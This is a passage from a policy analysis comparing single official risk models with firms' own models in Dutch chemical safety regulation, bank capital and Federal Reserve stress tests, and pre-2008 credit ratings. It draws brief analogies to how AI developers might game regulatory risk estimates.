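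The size of the safety zone is sensitive to this number. At a filling station that sells 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year and receives it from tankers without heat-resistant coating, the 10⁻⁶ contour lies 50 metres from the filling point. The distance would be 100 metres if a BLEVE during unloading were 50% more likely, and 190 metres if it were ten times as likely. Van Xanten and colleagues call the stability of the prescribed results "artificially high", because the rules don't let analysts vary the assumptions that matter.

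The Council also found an error that had been kept in the manual on purpose. The manual bases the chance of immediate ignition on how much gas escapes, but the chance actually depends on the cause. Gas from a tank that bursts in a fire will certainly ignite, while gas from a tank hit by a truck may not. According to the manual, the distinction by quantity was kept to stay as close as possible to earlier assessments. Comparability over time is one of the main benefits of a shared method, but here it was used to justify keeping an error.

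Another complaint is that the failure frequencies are fixed, so a company that inspects its tanks twice as often gets the same figure as one that does the minimum. Users told Uijt de Haag and colleagues that this was an important drawback, especially when a site was over the limit and the company wanted to solve the problem by making it safer. Fixed frequencies prevent companies from gaming the estimate by claiming credit for measures that exist only on paper, but they also remove the reward for real measures, because the estimate leaves out their effect on risk.

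### The government's reply

The government rejected most of this in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu*, 2011). It argued that the software and input values should change at most once every five years, because land-use decisions need stable and uniform results. It also argued that the calculation need not include safety measures, because permits require companies to use the best available techniques whether or not these lower the calculated risk.

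The ministry pointed out that the Council had shown the Dutch failure rates to be lower than the British ones, but not that they were wrong. RIVM had doubts about the British rates too, and attributed the difference to expert judgement about the same kind of historical data. The ministry preferred to compare the resulting safety distances. Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble (2011), in *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches*, had applied the very different British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods to one invented LPG plant and found similar safety distances.

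This is a reasonable defence of the distances, but a weaker defence of the method. The Council's figures suggest one way that errors can offset each other. The Dutch probability of a BLEVE is low, but the Dutch rule for estimating deaths from heat is pessimistic. Under that rule, a large tanker's BLEVE would kill at least half of those exposed out to 200 metres, compared with 130 metres under the British rule. If two errors cancel out, correcting only one makes the result worse, and comparing final distances can't reveal either error.

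The ministry conceded some smaller points. The distances around filling stations assumed that every LPG tanker had a pressure relief valve, although no law required one. The industry association said that all its members' tankers had them, but the ministry accepted that a tanker without one might still make deliveries. It also accepted that the credit for burying a tank was hard to justify, because the credit made a buried LPG tank look less likely to fail than a buried tank of nonflammable gas.

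The ministry also stressed that the rules allow companies to use another model. That model must make a difference to the planning decision, perform better than SAFETI-NL for the case in question, be well documented, and be available to other companies. Uijt de Haag and colleagues counted two requests in the first five years. RIVM could reject one immediately because information was missing. The other proposed a new model of burning gas jets for a natural gas site, and passed the technical review on condition that others could use the model. The new model gave shorter flames and a smaller contour. Two requests are too few to establish a pattern, but companies have a reason to look for better models only where the official one is too strict. If no one else can propose alternatives, there may be nobody looking for cases where the official model is too lenient.

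### Has anyone found a shared error?

Neither side in the debate used accident records to show whether the prescribed failure rate for pressure vessels is right. The manual puts the rate of sudden failure at 5 in ten million per vessel per year, so a country with 10,000 vessels would expect one failure in 200 years. Accident data could eventually reveal a hundredfold error in that rate, but would be unlikely to reveal a twofold or threefold one.

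The evidence of an error is better for the warehouse rules. RIVM's *Review van de methode voor het berekenen van acute gezondheidsrisico's* found that, according to the literature, fires in chemical warehouses are more likely than the method assumes. RIVM expected an update to raise the calculated risk close to warehouses and reduce the area affected further out. This is a common-mode error, but RIVM recommended more research before choosing a new value, so the size of the error is uncertain.

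The clearest measurement concerns gases heavier than air. After the Jack Rabbit II field experiments, the software's makers revised its model of how these gases spread, and it now predicts narrower but longer clouds. *Consequentieonderzoek / NERI* (Schulenberg, op den Dries and Mentink, 2024) recalculated the contours of 59 companies with the old and new versions of Safeti-NL. The area inside the 10⁻⁶ contour grew by up to 20% at three of the four chlorine sites, while at the fourth the contour depended on hydrogen instead. The area also grew at three of the five ammonia sites, including one where it grew by 20% to 60%. If the new model is more accurate, the old one understated the risk at all six sites.

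But this error is small compared with the disagreement that a single method removes. A 20% larger area means a radius about 10% larger, while the ASSURANCE teams' distances to the same contour differed by a factor of two. Across all 59 companies, the new contours included only one more vulnerable building. But this comparison somewhat favors the single method, because it counts only a shared error that someone has found and corrected. An error in the failure rates could be much larger.

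A single package lets analysts check all sites for such errors at once, by running the same files through two versions. It can also spread changes that nobody understands. At several sites, the contours grew because of toxic liquids, even though the new heavy-gas model does not apply to them. Schulenberg and colleagues had not expected this and recommended investigating the cause.

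## Bank capital: the banks' own models and the Federal Reserve's single model

The chemical plant comparisons show how much risk estimates can differ between teams that gain nothing from a low estimate. Banks do gain from a low estimate, because a bank that looks safer can do more business with the same capital. Regulators have let large banks estimate some of their own risks and have imposed a single official model for others, so economists have been able to study both arrangements.

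### How a risk estimate becomes a capital requirement

A bank's *capital* is roughly the part of its funding, provided by its owners, that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. If a bank makes €100 million of loans with €92 million of deposits and €8 million of its owners' money, it can lose €8 million and still repay its depositors. Owners tend to prefer less capital because they then earn the same profit on a smaller investment, so regulators set a minimum.

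A bank's minimum capital depends on *risk weights*, the percentages by which it multiplies its loans before adding them up. If the requirement is 8% of the weighted total, a €100 million loan with a weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital, and one with a weight of 50% needs €4 million. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards. Its first standard, in 1988, gave nearly all company loans the same weight, so a bank could lend to weaker companies at higher interest without needing more capital. To remove that incentive, the second standard, in 2004, let large banks use their own estimates of risk if their supervisors approved the models.

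Even then, the Committee required all the banks to use the same formula. Each bank's main input was the *probability of default*, the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. The table shows the 2004 formula's results for a company loan with two and a half years to run, assuming the bank would lose 45% of the money in a default.

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
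|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | 115% | €9.2 million |

A bank that estimates a borrower's chance of default at 0.5% when it is really 1% holds a quarter less capital than it should. Its supervisor will have trouble proving the mistake. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 1% chance of default, about ten default in an average year, but far fewer do in a good year, and there can be several good years in a row.

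### The same borrowers at different banks

For the Basel Committee's 2013 *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book*, 32 large international banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies. They ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about the level of risk. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the disagreement could move the reported ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though 22 of the 32 banks were within one point of the benchmark. The Committee also found that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights across the banks' real portfolios came from differences in what the banks owned.

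Another Committee exercise that year covered trading portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the banks' models gave capital requirements ranging from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of that spread arose because national supervisors had imposed different rules on their banks.

These gaps are small compared with the thousandfold disagreements over the risk of an ammonia plant. Banks have long records of defaults and price movements, while chemical engineers have very few records of large ammonia tanks bursting. AI developers are closer to the chemical engineers in this respect.

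The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, used similar evidence to justify a single model. Its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) cites two other studies, one British and one American, in which banks' models gave materially different estimates for the same portfolios. If supervisors relied on such models, two banks with the same risks could face different requirements. But this variation doesn't show that banks are gaming their models, since honest errors would also make estimates differ. To detect gaming, researchers have to find out whether banks underestimate risk more where a low estimate benefits them more.

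### Errors that follow the incentive

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared German banks' estimates of default risk with actual default rates. The banks adopted the new rules one portfolio at a time, so for several years a single bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights. For loans under the models, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. The paper found no comparable understatement for loans under fixed weights, where the estimates did not affect capital requirements.

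That comparison addresses the most obvious innocent explanation, that the 2008 crisis surprised everyone, because a crisis should have made a bank's estimates wrong for both groups of loans. Interest rates also suggest that the banks knew the loans made under the model-based rules were riskier than their estimates implied. Those loans had lower risk weights, yet they defaulted more often and the banks charged more interest on them.

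American evidence comes from loans that several banks make jointly to one company. Each bank estimates the same borrower's probability of default, so differences between their estimates can't come from the borrower. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates. This held when they compared a bank with itself at different times, so the cause is unlikely to be that some banks have more optimistic analysts. Across a portfolio, the difference in estimated default probability was as large as one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, so they were less informative as well as too low.

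Estimates of trading losses can be checked sooner, because they can be compared with actual results every day. A bank reports its *value at risk*, a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If the figure is accurate, the bank should have two or three such days, called exceptions, in a year of 250 trading days. Under the Basel rules of the time, a bank with up to four exceptions a year faced no penalty. If it had five or more, its supervisor raised the multiplier that converts value at risk into required capital, from 3 to as much as 4.

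In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that large American, Canadian and European banks had more exceptions, meaning losses above their own stated limits, after their capital fell. A fall of one standard deviation was associated with more than one extra exception in the next quarter, whereas accurate limits would produce about 0.6 exceptions a quarter in total. The penalty did little to prevent this, presumably because underreporting gives a bank short of capital immediate relief and the penalty comes later.

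Banks sometimes overstate their risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien studied six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000 and found that their value-at-risk figures were mostly too high, although the losses that did exceed those figures clustered in the market turmoil of August to October 1998. The bias may depend on how badly a bank needs a low figure, which would fit both this finding and the later work. AI developers would need a low figure most just before an important release.

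Banks that use separate models can also make errors in the same direction when they all need low risk figures. Begley and colleagues found that banks underreported risk most often when the whole financial system was in trouble, which is when many banks are short of capital at once. A regulator who treated each bank's estimate as independent evidence would therefore have been most wrong in a crisis.

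### A mandatory second calculation

The Basel Committee let banks keep their own models but limited how much they could gain from using them. Under its 2017 agreement, a bank also calculates its risk-weighted assets by a standard method common to all banks. It must use its own figure or 72.5% of the standard one, whichever is higher. This minimum is called the *output floor*.

Suppose three banks each have risk-weighted assets of €100 billion by the standard method, and must hold capital of 10% of the final figure.

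| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model | €85bn | €70bn | €50bn |
| 72.5% of the standard figure | €72.5bn | €72.5bn | €72.5bn |
| Figure the bank must use | €85bn | €72.5bn | €72.5bn |
| Required capital | €8.5bn | €7.25bn | €7.25bn |

Bank C would need only €5 billion without the floor. The floor prevents any bank from using its model to save more than 27.5% of the standard requirement, so Bank C gains nothing by lowering its estimate further. A regulator can enforce the floor without proving that any estimate is dishonest, which is a considerable advantage because that proof took so long in Germany.

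One drawback of the floor is that Bank C now needs as much capital as Bank B, even though its loans may be the safest of the three. Bank C could respond by replacing safe loans with riskier ones that have the same standard weight, which was the problem with the 1988 rules. The floor also does not correct Bank A's own figure of €85 billion, which could be far too low. Because all banks share the standard weights, a mistake in them affects every bank whose capital requirement the floor determines.

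Countries are introducing the floor at different speeds. The European Union started at 50% in January 2025 and is raising the floor in steps, to 55% in 2026 and a planned 72.5% in 2030, though some softer treatment lasts longer. The United Kingdom's version is due to start on 1 January 2027. Canada reached 67.5%, then in 2025 postponed further increases indefinitely while it waited to see what other countries would do.

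American law already contains a stricter version, in which the largest banks calculate their requirements both ways and must satisfy the higher one. This amounts to a floor of 100%. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve made three proposals for new capital rules. Michael Barr, who sits on its Board and was its head of bank supervision from 2022 until early 2025, voted against all three. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) supported many of their provisions but opposed the proposals because he thought that they and the planned changes to stress tests would together leave banks with less capital.

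### One official model for large American banks

In a *stress test*, analysts estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined crisis. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury ran the first large American one in 2009, when investors didn't trust the banks' own accounts of their losses. According to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), officials wrote a scenario worse than forecasters expected, including a further steep fall in house prices, and estimated each bank's losses under it. Ten of the 19 institutions had to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of the ten found the money from private sources within six months, and bank shares recovered.

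The test then became annual. Banks supply detailed data on their loans and securities, and the Federal Reserve runs the data through models its own staff built. Two banks with the same portfolio therefore get the same result for it. AI regulators lack this comparability. In some cases, mainly for trading losses, the staff use figures from the banks' own models instead.

Since 2020 the result has directly set part of each bank's capital requirement, the *stress capital buffer*. This buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio in the scenario plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If a bank starts at 12%, drops to 9% in the scenario and plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%.

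Under the 2019 policy, the staff also choose the assumption that gives larger losses when two are equally reasonable. The shared error c in the statistical model remains, but the staff try to push it towards overstating the risk. A regulator with a single model can apply this rule to every bank, whereas a bank that is short of capital and uses its own model has a strong incentive to choose assumptions that give smaller losses.

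### Why the Federal Reserve kept the details back

For years the Federal Reserve published the scenario and a general description of its models but withheld the full equations. In 2013 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, acknowledged the banks' complaint that the models were a black box. He warned that if all banks adopted the official model, the result would be a "model monoculture" in which one mistake could affect them all.

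A notice that accompanied the 2019 policy gave fuller reasons. Banks that knew the equations could rearrange their assets to improve their results without reducing their risk. They might all move into assets whose risk the model underestimates, which would make their holdings more alike. They might also copy the official model and stop developing their own, and then nobody would be looking for the risks it misses. The first problem is gaming, and the other two are common-mode errors, one in the banks' holdings and one in their risk models.

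The Federal Reserve settled on partial disclosure. It described the models in more detail and published their estimated loss rates for groups of loans and for some hypothetical portfolios, so banks could see how the models treated sample cases without seeing every equation. It also refused to tell any bank anything it did not tell the public, because banks that had participated longer would otherwise know more than new participants.

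The scenario changes every year, which gives some further protection. But officials have to publish it by mid-February, and it normally takes the familiar form of a severe recession in which unemployment peaks at 10% or more.

### When secrecy is worth its cost

Suppose there are two kinds of loan, and both would lose 8% of their value in a severe recession. The regulator's model predicts losses of 4% on the first kind and 12% on the second. If the regulator publishes the model, a bank can put all its money into the first kind and hold half the capital it needs. If other banks do the same, the whole industry holds one type of loan and too little capital.

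If the model is secret, a cautious bank will split its lending equally between the two kinds of loan. The errors then cancel, and the projected loss is the correct 8%. But some banks only know how to make one kind of loan. To be sure of passing, these banks have to hold 12% capital or lend a third less than they safely could.

Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse a general version of this choice in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their model, disclosure leads to gaming, while secrecy makes banks avoid useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier. Some disclosure may still be best, for example if a capital shortfall would do little damage or banks have a strong appetite for risk.

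The first of those conditions supports secrecy in AI, where a shortfall in safeguards could be catastrophic. However, Leitner and Williams assume that disclosure leads to gaming, so a regulator has to look at banks' actual behavior to learn how much gaming to expect.

### What researchers found under partial disclosure

The results soon became easy to predict, even without the equations. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that, for banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Results were also highly correlated across the different scenarios of the 2014 test. Changing the details of the recession each year therefore did little to make the results less predictable, and Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios.

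Predictable results make gaming easier but are not themselves evidence of it. A large bank's loans change slowly, so an accurate test would also produce similar results in consecutive years.

In 2015, Hirtle, Kovner and McKay of the New York Fed looked for a model monoculture. They compared three years of public loss projections for the official scenario, both the Federal Reserve's and those the banks had to make themselves. If banks were copying the Federal Reserve, the two sets should have converged. The evidence was mixed for the industry as a whole. Three rounds are very few, and a bank might also move towards the official projection because it had found a fault in its own. The banks could see only the Federal Reserve's results, so the study can't show what they would do with its full model.

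The banks' holdings show more sign of convergence. *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2019) found that the largest banks' loan portfolios had become more alike since annual testing began. Banks with poor results tended to shift their portfolios towards those of banks with good results. Each bank became more diversified, which should make it safer, but they diversified in similar ways and so became more exposed to the same shocks. The Federal Reserve had feared that full disclosure would lead to this pattern, but it appeared while the equations were still secret. Banks could see from the published results which portfolios did well.

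The banks responded to the tests partly by reducing their actual risk, which is different from making a portfolio look safer than it is. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers, some of whom presumably deserved credit.

The clearest example of gaming comes from Barr's 2025 speech. In the late 2010s some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, yet they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn the banks would have had to keep renewing the contracts at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr does not name the banks or give a total, and he tells the story to argue against disclosure.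 Still, the example shows that banks can exploit a familiar scenario without knowing the equations behind the result.

Barr's other precedent is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guarantee a large share of American mortgages. Their regulator wrote its model into public rules. In a 2015 study of the test's failure, Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator had left the model unchanged for years while the mortgage market changed, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. Both companies met the requirement until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. The test failed mainly because the shared model was outdated, and it would have failed even if neither company had gamed it.

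### The decision to publish

Large banks had long complained that the secret models made their capital requirements volatile and sometimes unfair. According to Hintze (2026), the banks had support inside the Federal Reserve, including from Randal Quarles, who led supervision until 2021. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would make the test more transparent. The banks' trade associations sued that month, arguing that the public had a right to comment on the models and scenarios.

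The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal published in the Federal Register that November, would give the banks most of what they wanted. The Federal Reserve would publish full documentation of its models every year and invite comments on each year's scenarios and on any important model change. It published the documentation for the 2026 models with the proposal.

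The case for publication is serious. The buffer can tie up billions of dollars of a bank's capital, and a bank can't properly challenge a mistake if it can't see how officials calculated the buffer. Outside researchers can't find errors in equations they haven't seen. According to the proposal, publication would also let banks plan better and lend more, because they would know how much capital each line of business will need. This would address the underinvestment problem in Leitner and Williams's model.

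Barr voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate, and to adjust their balance sheets temporarily around the test. He also raises Bernanke's warning that if banks manage themselves by the official model, they will invest less in their own models and may crowd into the same assets. Officials can't take the equations back if this goes badly.

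He is also sceptical about the comments, because banks will object only where a model is too strict. Each round of corrections will therefore tend to lower the requirements. Dutch chemical companies had the same one-sided incentive to propose alternatives to the official software. Academics and campaign groups can point out lenient assumptions, but they have less money at stake and no access to the banks' confidential data.

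Barr said some of the changes already made the models less conservative. Using the new models for credit, market and operational losses in the 2024 or 2025 test would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion. Officials expected a new model of bank revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and costs, and banks would then have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

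Both sides expect banks that can't predict their capital requirement to hold extra capital in case it rises. Barr considers this cushion a benefit of uncertainty because it absorbs losses in a crisis. The banks object that the extra capital could support more lending. Neither side has shown how large the gaming would be. Barr criticizes the proposal for accepting that gaming will increase without estimating by how much, but he gives no estimate either.

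### What the Federal Reserve adopted

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*. He had predicted that public comment would make the tests stagnate, and the freeze left banks with outdated requirements while officials waited for the comments. A one-year delay is weak evidence of lasting stagnation, but it shows that consultation can slow an update.

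The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against, and the rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals, according to 鲍 (*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). On 3 December the trade associations told a court in Ohio that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

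From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two most recent results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Federal Reserve expects the changes together to cut the yearly volatility of requirements by about half, without much effect on total capital. Averaging alone would halve the typical yearly change if each result were independent of the last. With averaging, a bank that takes on more risk will at first see only half the resulting increase in its buffer. A bank that makes its books look better for one test will get half the resulting reduction in each of two years.

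Another change makes the test slightly harder to prepare for. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, so a bank will gain less by protecting itself against only one kind of shock. Taking the worse of two results follows the same logic as the output floor, although the official models still calculate both losses.

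### Using the banks' own projections as well

Til Schuermann, a former New York Fed economist, argued in 2026 that supervisors should use the banks' own projections as well as the official ones. In the consultation before the 2019 policy, one commenter had made a similar suggestion, which was to use the official model for one of the Federal Reserve's two assessments and the banks' models for the other. The Federal Reserve refused because requirements based on different models would not be comparable.

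Michelle Bowman, the current head of supervision, favours a looser version. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*, reports that she thinks examiners and banks should compare the official results with the banks' internal tests. A bank's own analysts may know of a risk that the official model leaves out, and a large gap between the two projections would give an examiner a reason to investigate.

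A bank's projection could become as biased as its risk weights did. If a high internal projection led to a higher capital requirement, banks would soon stop producing high ones. But banks might not spend much on projections that had no consequences. It is probably best for examiners to judge a bank on the quality of its analysis without using its projection to set the requirement.

Barr would go further and separate even the official stress test from the capital requirement. A general rule would set the buffers, at a level high enough to make up the difference, and supervisors would use the stress test to look for weaknesses. They could then vary the scenarios freely and keep the models secret, and banks would have less reason to game the result. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, which implies attaching weaker consequences to a measure that can be gamed. Barr acknowledges that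 the requirements would fit individual banks less well, and he would let the Federal Reserve impose a special requirement in exceptional cases.

### Why the evidence is uneven

The case against the banks' own models is strong because researchers tested it in three ways. They compared several banks' estimates for the same borrower, loans under two sets of rules within the same bank, and stated limits with daily losses. All three comparisons showed risk estimates that were too low where banks had most to gain. The evidence that banks gamed the Federal Reserve's single model is mainly Barr's account of the recession contracts and some convergence in what banks own, though the convergence also has innocent explanations.

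That difference doesn't establish that a single model is harder to game. When every bank uses the same equations, there is no second estimate to compare with one that makes a bank look too safe, and only a severe recession would show how wrong the projections were. The American banks also couldn't see the details of the official model. The first buffers based on the published models are due in 2027, so the Federal Reserve's record so far is evidence about a shared method with secret equations, and much weaker evidence about one that every AI developer could read in advance.

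## Credit ratings before 2008: a shared assumption and published software

The Federal Reserve's published models have not yet gone through a severe recession. The models that credit rating agencies used for mortgage investments went through one within a few years, so their errors are documented.

Rating agencies grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. The best grade is AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB, and anything lower is "junk". *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that by some accounts three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue about 98% of all ratings. Investors follow the grades partly because rules require them to. Many funds cannot buy debt below a minimum grade, and the Basel rules let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade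 ones. A bank that could turn BBB debt into AAA debt could therefore sell it at a profit.

### How risky debts became safe investments

The device for this was the *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO). A bank pools many debts and sells claims on the income, called *tranches*, which are paid in a fixed order of priority. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after all the others have been wiped out.

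Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain this with two bonds that each pay $1 unless they default, which each does 10% of the time. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, that happens 1% of the time, so the bank has made a fairly safe claim out of two risky ones. If the bonds always default together, it happens 10% of the time and the tranche is no safer than the bonds. In general, if p is each bond's default probability and r is the correlation between the two defaults,

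chance that both default = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With r at 0.3 the senior tranche defaults 3.7% of the time, and with r at 0.5 it defaults 5.5% of the time. (This correlation is between defaults. The error correlation ρ in earlier sections is between the mistakes in different estimates.)

Real pools held a hundred or so debts, and all three agencies rated them with versions of one model, the *Gaussian copula*. It gives each debt a random score, part of which comes from a factor common to the whole pool. A debt defaults if its score falls below a cut-off. The analyst supplies the correlation between the scores. This correlation differs from r, because two scores can move together without both crossing the cut-off.

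Take a very large pool of BBB mortgage securities, each with a 0.49% chance of defaulting within three years, which was S&P's assumption in 2006. Suppose that a security pays nothing after it defaults, and that the CDO's top tranche loses money only if more than 27% of the pool defaults. The simplest version of the model gives these results:

| Correlation between scores | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
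|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically zero |
| 0.3 | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 0.12% |
| 0.8 | 0.49% |

S&P assumed the same 0.008% for mortgage securities rated AAA, so at a correlation of 0.3 this tranche looks like a AAA investment. At 0.8 it is sixty times as risky and no safer than the BBB securities in the pool.

Those securities were tranches of earlier pools of home loans, and repackaging them magnified any mistake. Coval and colleagues simulated a CDO built from the middle tranches of 40 other CDOs. One of its tranches was rated AAA when the correlation within the original pools was 0.2, but dropped to around B, well into junk, when the correlation was 0.4. Raising the original bonds' five-year default probability from 5% to 7.5% lowered it to around BBB. The top tranches of the original 40 CDOs stayed at AAA after that increase.

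### Where the 0.3 came from

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people who had built, traded and rated these products. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), he traces how each agency arrived at its correlation.

In 2001, S&P set the correlation between companies in the same industry at 0.3, partly because this produced ratings similar to those from an older rule of thumb. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, it also used 0.3 for mortgage securities because too few of them had defaulted to allow a reliable estimate. Moody's used the past movements of its own ratings to estimate a correlation of 0.22 for securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories). It then added margins, such as 0.1 for securities issued at about the same time, which brought the figure to around 0.3. Fitch relied on expert judgement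 and seems to have used 0.55, but its software simulated one year at a time, which weakens the effect of correlation, so Fitch may have been no stricter in practice. Fitch also became less influential, as the share of CDOs it rated fell from about 65% before 2004 to 15% in 2006–7, while S&P and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95%.

At the time, 0.3 looked cautious. One estimate, based on losses from 1995 to 2002, put the correlation between pools of American home loans at 0.06. Critics attacked a different S&P assumption, the correlation of zero between companies in different industries. MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw before the crisis that 0.3 would be too low for mortgage securities.

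It was too low because the CDO analysts counted the benefit of diversification twice. A mortgage security already contained loans from all over the country, so one family's illness or one town's factory closure hardly affected it. The remaining risk was mostly a nationwide fall in house prices, which would hit every such security at once. The analysts nevertheless treated each security like one company's bond, with plenty of individual risk left to average out. In all three agencies, one group rated the mortgage securities and another rated the CDOs made from them, and each followed its usual practice.

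### Predicted and actual failures

MacKenzie compares the default rates in S&P's CDO software in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Assumed three-year default rate | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

Few of the AAA mortgage securities in this table had defaulted. The John Locke Foundation's *Maybe the ratings agencies weren't to blame for the Great Recession* (2018) summarizes research by Ospina and Uhlig, who found that investors who bought AAA mortgage securities early and held them made money.

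The CDOs made from lower-rated mortgage securities did much worse. By 2009, about 30% of the asset-backed CDOs issued in 2005 had suffered an "event of default", which typically means the pool was worth less than the face value of the tranches originally rated AAA. For those issued in 2007, the share was over 80%.

Griffin and Tang tracked the AAA ratings of 916 CDOs of all kinds in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009). By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% were still AAA, 31.2% had fallen to CC, close to the bottom of the scale, and 3.9% had reached D, the grade for default. Fitch's standard allowed a AAA tranche a 0.08% chance of default over seven years.

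The agencies also corrected their ratings together. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), count more than 2,000 downgrades of such products in November 2007. According to the Senate report, the first mass downgrades, in July 2007, triggered the collapse of the market where investors could have resold these securities. Many investors had relied on the same two agencies' ratings when they bought, so they learned of the mistake at the same time.

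### Building deals to fit the software

Griffin and Tang report that the banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software, and that anyone could download Fitch's as a spreadsheet. A bank could try out a pool of assets, see how large a AAA tranche the software would allow, and change the deal before asking for a rating. Griffin and Tang give the example of a tranche that could withstand losses of 30.72% when the AAA standard required 30%. They add that such figures could result from several rounds of discussion between the bank and the agency.

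The easiest way to exploit the software was to choose which debts went into a CDO. The software used each asset's rating but ignored its interest rate, even though investors usually demand higher interest on debt they think is riskier. In 1999 a team at Prudential Securities noticed that some mortgage securities paid more interest than company debt with the same rating, and built a CDO out of them that became the template for later deals. Choosing assets this way left the official risk figure unchanged but probably raised the real risk. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said in June 2006 that the whole market was "rating-agency-driven at some level".

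Other economists later compared mortgage securities that had started with the same rating. Those inside CDOs had paid higher interest from the start, and their downgrades were at least twice as severe as those of securities left out. This is consistent with banks filling CDOs with the riskiest assets each rating allowed.

Many AAA tranches were larger than even the software allowed. Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's model results for their 916 CDOs and compared them with the ratings it gave. The AAA tranche exceeded the model's figure by an average of 12.1% of the whole deal, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. In the fifth of deals with the weakest model results, the model supported a AAA tranche of 42.6% of the deal, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the strongest fifth, there was almost no adjustment.

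Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for an agency to depart from its model, such as insurance on the deal or an experienced manager, did not explain the adjustments, and that deals with larger adjustments had more downgrades later. They also found that before April 2007 more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA. By their estimate, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed its own model and standards.

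This complicates the case against published methods. Banks could game the software because they had it, but the agency's discretion raised the ratings further. In these deals, applying the flawed model strictly would have been safer. A regulator who prescribed a method for estimating AI risk would have to decide who may override it, and whether they may raise or lower the estimate.

### Fees, shopping, data and misjudgement

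The usual explanation is that the agencies had a financial incentive to give high ratings. Banks paid them to rate their deals, and in 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating such products. Coval and colleagues quote an email in which an analyst complained that her firm's model left out half of one deal's risk, and said a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". According to the Senate report, Moody's and S&P had warned publicly about the mortgage market since 2003 but kept issuing inflated ratings.

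Fees probably explain the upward adjustments better than the 0.3 assumption. MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it for the income. When the agencies rated CDOs made from tranches of company-debt CDOs, their analysts assessed the underlying companies rather than just the tranches, which made the deals less profitable for the banks. The agencies had the same incentive to earn fees from these deals, but a single group was responsible for both layers of CDO.

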